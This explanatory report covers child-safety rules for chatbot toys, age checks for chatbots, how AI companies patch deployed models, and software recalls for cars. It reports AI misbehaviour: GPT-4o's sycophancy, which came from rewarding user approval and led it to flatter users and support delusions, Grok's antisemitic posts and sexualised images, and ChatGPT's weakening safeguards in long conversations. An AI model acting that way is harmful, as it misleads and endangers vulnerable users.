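On 23 November more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed that they were safe. They had found more than 50 on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving its age range as 16 to 18. Under the small-parts regulation, a "16+" label on a plush bunny would count for little if the same page advertised it for toddlers. The regulation would lead a laboratory to check whether the bunny's eyes come off, but it wouldn't require anyone to test the chatbot's conversation.

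By 20 November Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had already removed the toys that testers had flagged, according to Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. On 2 December the children's advocacy group Fairplay announced that Amazon had removed most chatbot toys aimed at children. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, notes that NBC News, in its own tests, got a plush cat to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail.

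Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Ulanoff (2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*) likens this to how the company screens fire extinguishers and life jackets. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements.

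Amazon, the largest online shop in the United States, has in effect created a premarket standard for AI toys before any regulator has. It may work well, because losing access to Amazon would hurt a small toy company far more than most fines. But Amazon hasn't explained how it will judge a toy, can change its policy at any time, and has no authority over what eBay sells. Removing a listing does nothing for families who already own the toy. The coalition had also asked for warnings and refunds.

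### Does the CPSC have authority over what a toy says?

In January 2026, Democratic senators Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey asked the CPSC how it would protect children from AI toys. According to Crowell & Moring's *Playtime With AI?* (2026), the senators worried that the toys might inhibit creativity, distort children's understanding of relationships and collect sensitive information even when they seemed to be off.

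In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair* on 16 February, Feldman (2026), the CPSC's acting chairman, said that the agency had always dealt with physical injury and was "not a content regulator". He argued that it had neither the expertise nor the authority to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm. He said it could act on a physical injury only if the product's "physical characteristics or operation" directly caused it. He wanted the industry to develop standards, and pointed to the children's online privacy law, COPPA, as an existing safeguard.

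Feldman is probably right about most of the senators' list. The agency's statute covers deaths, injuries and illnesses, so lost creativity falls outside it. A small agency that specialises in fires and choking would also be poorly placed to judge lost creativity. Congress could give the job to someone else, or change the law.

His position is weaker for words that lead to physical harm. Klein reports that a Miko 3 suggested a roof or a window as a place to jump from. If a child jumped, the injury would be physical, and because the toy is made to talk, its speech seems to be part of its "operation". The CPSC also already treats some words as defects. Under its regulation on reporting hazards, a well-designed and well-made product can still be defective if its instructions create a risk of injury. If a leaflet in the box told children how to light a match, the agency would surely not dismiss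 it as content.

A company could reply that instructions explain how to use a product, and that a conversation about matches has nothing to do with operating a toy bear. It could also raise free-speech objections. No court has settled the question for AI toys. A teddy bear is at least plainly an "article" that reaches consumers, which is less clear for an ordinary chatbot.

Feldman also said that the CPSC had found no evidence of AI in toys injuring children. That is weak evidence that the toys are safe, because they are new and few families own them. If they hurt 40 children a year, the agency's hospital sample might include a single case, and the notes might describe the toy only as a stuffed animal. Fisher-Price sold the Rock 'n Play for three years before it heard of a death. Feldman reminded manufacturers at the fair that they must report any harm they learn about, but a manufacturer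 who shares his view of the law may not think that a dangerous conversation has to be reported.

### California and New York ban the toys for now

California had regulated companion chatbots before it turned to toys. Under SB 243, passed in 2025, operators who know a user is a minor must tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. Operators must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). Kumma's spoken descriptions in 2025 might not have broken either of these last two rules, because they weren't images and didn't tell the user to do anything.

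SB 867 bans making or selling toys in California that include a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 10 September 2026. The text doesn't give a start date, so under the usual California rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which Giella confirms.

The definition of a toy changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The first draft, from Padilla (2025), covered products that the manufacturer designed or intended for children of 12 or younger. By May 2026 the age limit was 18. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), covers physical products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. Because this wording includes marketing, a company that advertises a bunny to toddlers can't avoid the ban by claiming that it intended the bunny for adults. The "3+" label on the truck fails under the same principle.

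New York followed on 24 November with a law of its own:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Toys covered | For children under 16 | For children aged 12 and under |
| Starts | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Lasts | Four years | Five years |
| Enforcement | People harmed can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day per violation |

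The New York penalties come from Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). Neither law takes effect in time for Christmas 2026.

California's ban has gaps. It applies only to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. A company could argue that a toy with no memory can't do this, which might at least encourage safer designs. Voice assistants in stand-alone speakers are exempt if they don't form relationships or provoke emotional responses. The law also doesn't remove toys that families already own.

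The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 and the Senate passed it unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. Padilla, who wrote the bill, said the moratorium would give lawmakers time to write proper safeguards. The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes moratoriums and prefers to study the toys first, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026).

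The industry's objection is partly fair, because a premarket standard lets a good product through, while this ban treats the current Kumma the same as Alilo's bunny. A company can't earn an exemption by testing its toy thoroughly. PIRG itself thinks chatbots could help children learn, for example by adapting lessons to each child. But there is no standard yet for a toy to pass, and selling the toys while researchers study them means that children take the risk. The ban's larger weakness is that it ends in 2031 whether or not California has written a standard by then. The toys could then return to the market, as magnets did after a court removed the first magnet rule.

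The federal government may also object to state bans on AI toys. A December 2025 executive order criticised state-by-state regulation of AI and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. But its proposals for overriding those laws exempt child safety, so toy bans look less vulnerable than most.

### Age limits for ordinary chatbots

If a chatbot is removed from a teddy bear, a child can still use one on a parent's phone. SB 867 doesn't apply to chatbots on phones, because a toy must be a physical product. The federal rules for children's products don't apply either, because a chatbot whose users are mostly older is a general-use product, even if millions of young people use it.

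A toy gets one age grade, and every copy has to meet the requirements for that grade. The manufacturer never needs to know who is playing with the toy. A hosted chatbot can respond differently to each user, which is potentially much better because adults can ask about things that wouldn't suit a child. But the provider first has to work out which users are children.

The simplest approach is an age limit in the terms of service. OpenAI's is 13, and Anthropic's is 18. Google's usual limit is 13 in the United States, but since 2025 it has let parents give younger children supervised access to its chatbot, Gemini. On its own, an age limit works like the "3+" label, since a child can get around it by entering a false date of birth. In a Pew Research Center survey published in October 2025, about 8% of American parents with a child of 12 or younger said the child used chatbots.

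Some providers now estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software bases its estimate on how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use the service and what age they gave. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, the person gets a more restricted version. An adult restricted by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

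The mistakes can be common. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults. It may have improved since, but at that rate a service with 10 million minors would give 1.2 million of them the adult version. Reducing this error means treating more adults as children. If the same service also had 90 million adult users and wrongly restricted 5% of them, the restricted version would have 8.8 million minors and 4.5 million adults, so about a third of its users would be adults.

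Estimating age from a face involves the same trade-off. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024, and the most accurate was off by an average of 3.1 years on a set of visa photographs. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, a service that admits anyone who appears to be 18 would let in about 40% of 17-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 25 would reduce that to about 2%, but about 78% of 22-year-olds would then have to show identification. These are rough estimates, and newer programs may do better with teenagers.

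Checking identity documents is more accurate, though a child can borrow a parent's. It also exposes users to data theft. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a customer service contractor. People without documents lose access, and people with a private problem may not ask about it. Age prediction avoids collecting documents, but the provider has to analyse everyone's behaviour, including that of adults who never agreed to have their age guessed.

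New York tried to limit these drawbacks in a separate chatbot law, which it passed in October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Providers must offer several ways to check age, at least one of which doesn't require government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Minors can still use chatbots, but the law bans certain features for them, including pretending to be human, building emotional dependency and encouraging self-harm, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

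Other companies and politicians favour excluding minors altogether. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended conversations to under-18s in November 2025, after families sued it over harm to teenagers. The GUARD Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for all minors. A ban makes errors in classifying users by age worse for both minors and adults, because a 17-year-old classified as an adult gets no protection designed for teenagers and an adult classified as 17 can't use the service at all.

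There is little public evidence that providers test their chatbots for the youngest children who use them. In December 2025, OpenAI published principles for how its models should treat users aged 13 to 17. Its age prediction separates minors from adults, so a nine-year-old who gets past the age limit will at best receive a version meant for teenagers. Toy companies do claim to test for younger children. Miko told Giella that its robot outperforms leading general-purpose models on its internal child-safety benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

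Another California law, which Newsom signed in September 2026, may make more of this work public. It requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children every year, publish the results, submit to an independent audit and show how they tried to remove those risks, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A developer might leave nine-year-olds out of its assessment because its terms exclude them. A toy company that relied on an age limit for a toy truck would have to show that the limit was reasonable.

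## How do AI companies fix a deployed model, and do the fixes last?

AI companies can often stop a hosted model's failure within hours or days. Whether the fix lasts depends largely on the cause. If a recent update caused the failure, the company can withdraw the update. If the failure comes from the model's original training, or from a feature the company wants to keep, the first fixes tend to be partial, and similar failures can continue for months.

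### Ways to patch a model

Suppose a chatbot has started to encourage distressed users to harm themselves. The quickest fix is often to change the system prompt, the chatbot's standing instructions, because this doesn't require changing the model. The developer could add an instruction to give the number of a crisis line. That instruction then goes into every conversation, including those about recipes, and the model may not follow it consistently.

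Rolling a service as large as ChatGPT back to an earlier version takes about a day, because the company has to avoid causing an outage. Users lose whatever the update improved and get back the faults of the earlier version. If every earlier version also encouraged self-harm, a rollback won't fix that problem.

Filters check what the user writes or what the model replies, and block anything that looks dangerous. The developer can make an existing filter stricter within hours, but a new one takes longer to build and test. The model can still produce the same replies, so the fix fails whenever the filter misses one. Strict filters also block harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 90% of dangerous conversations and 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would block 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

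Further training changes the model's weights, so it can make the model better at recognising distress instead of just hiding its worst replies. It usually takes weeks, because the developer has to collect examples, train the model and test the result. It can also change unrelated behaviour.

A developer can quickly turn off a feature, such as the chatbot's memory if dangerous replies appear mainly when it draws on earlier conversations. The developer could instead restrict the feature to adults or paying customers, but the hazard would remain for everyone who still has access.

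Finally, the developer can retire the model. Business customers need time to move to a replacement, so companies usually announce retirements in advance and rarely retire a model in an emergency. The replacement may have the same fault.

Companies often combine these measures. The table compares two failures at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and two at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok.

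| | GPT-4o's flattery | Grok's offensive posts | Grok's sexualised images | ChatGPT in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 24 April 2025 | 7 July 2025 | 23 December 2025 | No single date |
| Who noticed | Users | xAI, by its own account | The public | OpenAI, which cited users in crisis |
| Checks before release | Good scores, uneasy testers | None described | Risk rated "low" | Not disclosed |
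| First fix | After 3 days | After 16 hours | After about two weeks | By October 2025 |
| Later fix | Rollback complete after 5 days | Old instructions removed within days | Wider block after three weeks | More changes in May 2026 |
| Afterwards | Related problems remained | Followed similar failures in February and May | Unresolved in June 2026 | Work continues |

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Many users complained, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions.

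OpenAI monitored the reaction over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began a rollback on Monday. The remedy came five days after release, much faster than toy recalls, which take about two years on average. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the faulty version almost certainly reached more people in a weekend than the Rock 'n Play did in ten years.

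OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of reply that users had given a thumbs-up. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no specific test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released the update. That reaction was a poor guide to the hazard because the users could only say what they enjoyed, and they enjoyed the sycophancy.

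OpenAI then added sycophancy to its tests and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when other results look good. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but didn't make GPT-4o safe for vulnerable users. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That autumn, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

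### Grok's offensive posts

Grok answers people publicly on X, Musk's social network. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the software behind Grok's account and accidentally restored old instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok was soon praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

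Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's explanation. Staff noticed the posts the next morning, and the update had been running for 16 hours when the company disabled the account. They experimented with the instructions until they found the lines responsible. xAI then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still talk to Grok privately while the account was disabled.

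This failure was unusually easy to diagnose because the cause was a few lines of English that anyone could read. xAI could probably also have caught it easily beforehand by running the new software on a few hundred existing posts, including some hateful ones. The company described no such test in its explanation.

xAI also had earlier warnings. In February an xAI engineer instructed Grok to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. In May an unauthorised change to the instructions led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI responded with controls on who could edit the instructions and a promise of constant monitoring. Those controls addressed unauthorised changes, but the July failure came from an ordinary update. Each time the company corrected the instructions quickly, but it lacked a reliable way to stop a bad change from reaching users.

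### Grok's sexualised images

Grok's account on X had been able to edit pictures since spring 2025. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including other people's. Users began making sexualised images of real women and children. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), give a detailed timeline.

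X and xAI said they learned of the problem on 28 December and started removing images. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the Grok account about "lapses in safeguards". xAI introduced the first technical restrictions on 8 January, blocking the account from producing such images and limiting its image tools to paying subscribers. On 14 January it extended the block to the other versions of Grok.

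The delay mattered because Grok was producing sexualised images so quickly. Outside estimates for the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January range from 1.8 million to about 3 million images, or roughly 160,000 to 270,000 a day. The commissioner didn't endorse either estimate. xAI could have switched off image editing on the first day while it worked on a better fix.

The restrictions helped on X itself. The non-profit AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled around New Year, and in close to 10% by mid-January. But the group also examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity (Euronews, 2026).

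Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading clothed photographs of themselves and asking for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. With so few requests, the fall could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so the industry was capable of preventing the problem.

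In March X told the commissioner that violations had fallen by about half. It didn't say from what total, and xAI gave no figures for Grok's separate app. In June the commissioner concluded that the companies hadn't shown that their safeguards worked. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described similar failures that month. In November two state attorneys general sued over the images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

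The companies blamed "adversarial users" for getting around the safeguards and said they were taking all reasonable steps. They rejected the commissioner's recommendation to suspend the image tool until they could show it was safe, but agreed to annual outside audits.

xAI had thought about this hazard in advance. Its privacy assessment noted that someone could use Grok to create images for sexual exploitation, but rated the risk from occasional sexualised deepfakes as "low" because of the existing safeguards. It didn't assess the public account separately, reasoning that the account only gave people another way to reach existing features. In ISO/IEC's terms, xAI had identified the hazard but underestimated exposure. A button on other people's pictures, with results that users could easily post, made misuse much easier. The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said the measures "should’ve been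 put in place at the outset, not after the fact", according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

### ChatGPT in long conversations

ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations, and no particular update explains why. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions wanting to die, but give a harmful answer many messages later. It also acknowledged that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and mentioned recent "heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT during a crisis.

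OpenAI had no good version to restore, so it turned to slower measures. The following week, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By late October it had retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65%, and that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

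OpenAI was still working on the problem seven months later. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious risk arises. OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%, and called the wider task a "long-term challenge". The same month, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative, which the company had suggested in August 2025.

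The October and May tests must have measured different things, because a model that is already 95% reliable can't become 50% more reliable. The May tests concentrated on conversations where the danger becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI had probably fixed much of what it measured in October and then found harder cases. That is progress, but a high score shows only that the model handles the situations in the test.

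The figures also come from OpenAI's own tests and estimates, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A 65% reduction still leaves about a third of the unsatisfactory responses. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users each week have a conversation that explicitly indicates possible suicidal planning or intent. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people.

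### Which failures get a public response

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusually frank. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines how companies and others responded to the 962 incidents that were in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, before any of the four failures above. Since 2023, the database's editors have tried to tag public responses from the companies that built or used the AI system. At the time of the study, they had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents.

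Only five of those reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. (One passage in the paper gives the total as 64 reports, but the number of official statements is the same.) In some of the others, companies answered questions from journalists or regulators, often blaming a supplier or the user. Many contained no company response and recorded what victims, parents or politicians had said. Even in the official statements, companies promised to learn from the failure without explaining what they had learned.

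A response was no more likely when there was an obvious company to hold responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents where nobody knew who was responsible, mostly deepfakes, were 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. The people affected had nobody to sue or complain to, so they went to schools, the police and legislators.

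Richards and colleagues also suspect that companies respond more fully when they harm another organisation. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but in a later case that harmed an organisation, it opened a formal investigation within a month. The researchers found no responses from large AI developers when another business had built the failed product on their language model.

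All of this comes from a small and uneven sample, because the database relies on English-language news. Companies may have fixed some faults without disclosing them, which would leave other developers unaware that their models may have the same faults.

### Does a fix carry over to similar cases?

Ideally, training a model not to give one dangerous reply would also stop it from giving the same reply in different words, and would change nothing else. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives examples of fixes that also worked on reworded versions, fixes that changed behaviour they shouldn't have, and fixes that undid earlier ones.

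*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Training on a single example of a safe refusal restored refusals to many other harmful requests in models that had lost much of their caution after training on 100 harmful examples. It made little difference which model had written the refusal. However, the original models already knew how to refuse. A single example may be enough to restore a behaviour a model has already learned, but not to teach a new one, such as noticing a crisis that develops over several weeks.

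Later fixes can also undo earlier ones. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested a series of small add-on patches for toxic language, bias and harmful requests. With only the patch for toxic language, the model had a toxicity rate of 43%. After training for the other two problems, the rate was 85%, although the model handled harmful requests safely 94% of the time. Keeping the earlier patches unchanged while adding new ones resulted in a toxicity rate of 93%. The experiment used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current products. The results are still a reason for developers to retest old failures after every new fix.

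Training a filter can also affect its behaviour beyond the intended task. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), researchers trained a model to flag harmful requests about computer security, and it began flagging other kinds of harm too. When they asked it instead whether the user was French, it still answered yes for the harmful security requests. Further training in following instructions largely corrected both problems but slightly reduced accuracy.

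Developers often have only a few examples of a failure to work from. *Harness-R1* (2026) tested a similar situation by showing AI models ten failed attempts at a task and asking them to patch the software around the model that had failed. Patches from two leading general-purpose models slightly worsened average performance on new tasks, and the results varied a lot between runs. A model trained specifically to write such patches improved performance every time. The study used tasks like online shopping, so it isn't direct evidence about safety, but it suggests that a patch based on a handful of complaints can easily fit those complaints and little else.

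In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, a public example of overcorrection. Richards and colleagues suggest that the pictures may have resulted from an attempt to correct biased images. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and took about six months to begin restoring the feature.

AI companies usually try to keep a failure from returning by adding a permanent test for it, which they run on later versions. OpenAI did this with sycophancy and then with emotional reliance, and has also developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Such tests make a known failure less likely to return unnoticed, but, like product standards, they mostly cover problems that somebody has already found.

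### Products that a fix doesn't reach

A company's quickest patches to its own chatbot, which change its instructions or filters, may not reach products that other businesses have built on the same model. Those businesses use the model through a developer interface, or API, which normally leaves out the instructions and some of the filters in the company's own app. This can be reasonable, because a hospital and a games studio need different instructions and neither wants its product to change without warning.

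Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, NPR reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the story and the underlying study by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. The study found that Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions about voting, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers had done part of their work through the developer interface. The non-profit said it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar.

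The comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right. If the non-profit is right, the website's safeguards made little difference to these answers, but if Anthropic is right, people using other companies' apps may have been getting worse information than people using Claude directly. Anthropic also said it had recently updated the website's instructions to improve how Claude responds to requests for voting advice, a change that wouldn't automatically reach those apps.

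This gap already existed in 2024, when Anthropic said that its election safeguards would reach its chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer version later, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Anthropic's own tests for the 2026 midterms had also looked reassuring. It reported that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of election questions, but those figures measure how often the models looked for current information, not how often they answered correctly.

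Products can also stay on an old model and miss improvements made to newer ones. The Kumma teddy bear still used GPT-4o by default in November 2025, three months after ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5.

Open-weight models are even harder to correct, because people can keep old copies. The developer can ask popular download sites to remove the old version, but anyone who has it can pass it on. Anyone with the skill can also train the safeguards out of the new version. Unlike the number of recalled toys in use, which falls over time, the number of copies of a model can keep growing.

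### Users who want the old model back

Some people miss a model after its developer withdraws it. When xAI corrected Grok in July 2025, some users complained that the company had lobotomised it and called for the return of "MechaHitler". Many of these users were trolls, and xAI had little reason to act on their complaints.

The following month, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had come to rely on GPT-4o for companionship. Within days OpenAI restored access for paying customers, and it didn't remove the model from ChatGPT for good until February 2026.

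Owners of a recalled product can keep it, as some childcare centres did with inclined sleepers. Users can't keep a hosted model after the company withdraws it, so a withdrawal is far more effective than a recall. But they can cancel their subscriptions, and the users who object most strongly may include those who have become most dependent on the model. If the company restores the model to retain these customers, it also restores the hazard for the people it is most likely to harm.

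## How do car and medical device rules handle software that changes after sale?

US regulators already oversee software that companies change after selling it, in both cars and medical devices. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes if it finds a defect. Makers of many medical devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them, and may need it again before changing the software.

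### When a software update counts as a recall

Many cars can download new software at home. If an update corrects a safety defect, US law treats it as a recall, just as it would a repair at a garage. For example, an update that prevents the car from rolling through stop signs is a recall, while one that adds a game to the dashboard screen is not.

Once a carmaker decides its vehicles have a safety defect, it has about a week to tell NHTSA. Its report must describe the defect, the vehicles involved, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy, which must be free. NHTSA publishes the report. The company must also notify owners and tell NHTSA every quarter how many vehicles it has fixed.

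Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has objected to calling these updates "recalls", because owners don't have to take the car in. The word does confuse people, but legally treating an update as a recall creates a public record of the fault and lets NHTSA check whether the manufacturer has kept a specific promise.

The carmaker is the first to judge whether a fault is a safety defect, so it can be tempted to send out a fix without reporting the fault. In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla why it hadn't filed a recall for an update that helped its cars detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles.

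Sometimes a fix works well enough without a recall. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating complaints that some Teslas braked for no reason, and Tesla sent out a software update early that year. The agency had 300 reports when it opened the case, but received only 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost (2026), a Chinese business news site. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the case in July 2026 because it had seen little hazard to drivers. Some owners may have stopped complaining, but that probably doesn't explain such a large fall.

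### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, and it reviewed roughly 1,000 crashes. Foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to have contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes.

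On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. The software was working as its designers intended, but Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla agreed to the recall while disputing NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

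According to Tesla's list, quoted by Teslarati, the remedy was an update that included more prominent warnings, extra checks when a driver switches on the automatic steering, and suspension of the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. The update reached cars quickly. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) implies a correction rate of 90% by the end of March 2024 and almost 99% by the end of 2025, compared with about 62% for recalled vehicles in general.

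But the update may not have solved the problem. On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested updated cars with the camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Tesla had also sent other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

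Twenty crashes don't prove that the remedy failed. With two million cars on the road, some crashes would happen even after a good fix, so a fair test would compare crashes per mile before and after the update. The reversible remedy and the unchanged warnings are better reasons for doubt, because they concern how the fix works, not how many crashes followed it. Almost every owner has the remedy, but NHTSA doesn't appear to have decided whether it is good enough. The agency's query still seemed to be open in early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

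### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo owns its driverless taxis, so it can change their software without asking anyone, much as OpenAI can change ChatGPT.

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off.

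Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. They wrote a fix instead of restoring the earlier release, and the company installed it between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed the report on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles and listing 12 police citations and no collisions. The recall added a dated public account of the fault, its cause and the fix, but it repaired nothing, because by then every car had had the new software for at least three weeks. Waymo filed the report within four months of releasing the faulty software, far sooner than the average toy recall.

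The behaviour recurred after Waymo told Austin's school district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district counted 19 violations that autumn, five of them after the letter, according to correspondence in NHTSA's files. Some of the cars in those five violations may still have had the old software, because Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November. But the district's count had risen to 23 by late January, Education Week (2026) reported.

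One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes how a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so this mistake isn't unique to computers. A better prediction model wouldn't have helped, because the car had correctly stopped and drove on after the worker's wrong answer. The recall had addressed only one of at least two causes of the hazard.

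The district repeatedly asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo has accepted similar limits elsewhere. According to NHTSA, when Waymo found in 2026 that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving until it had a software remedy. This is like turning off a chatbot feature while engineers work on it.

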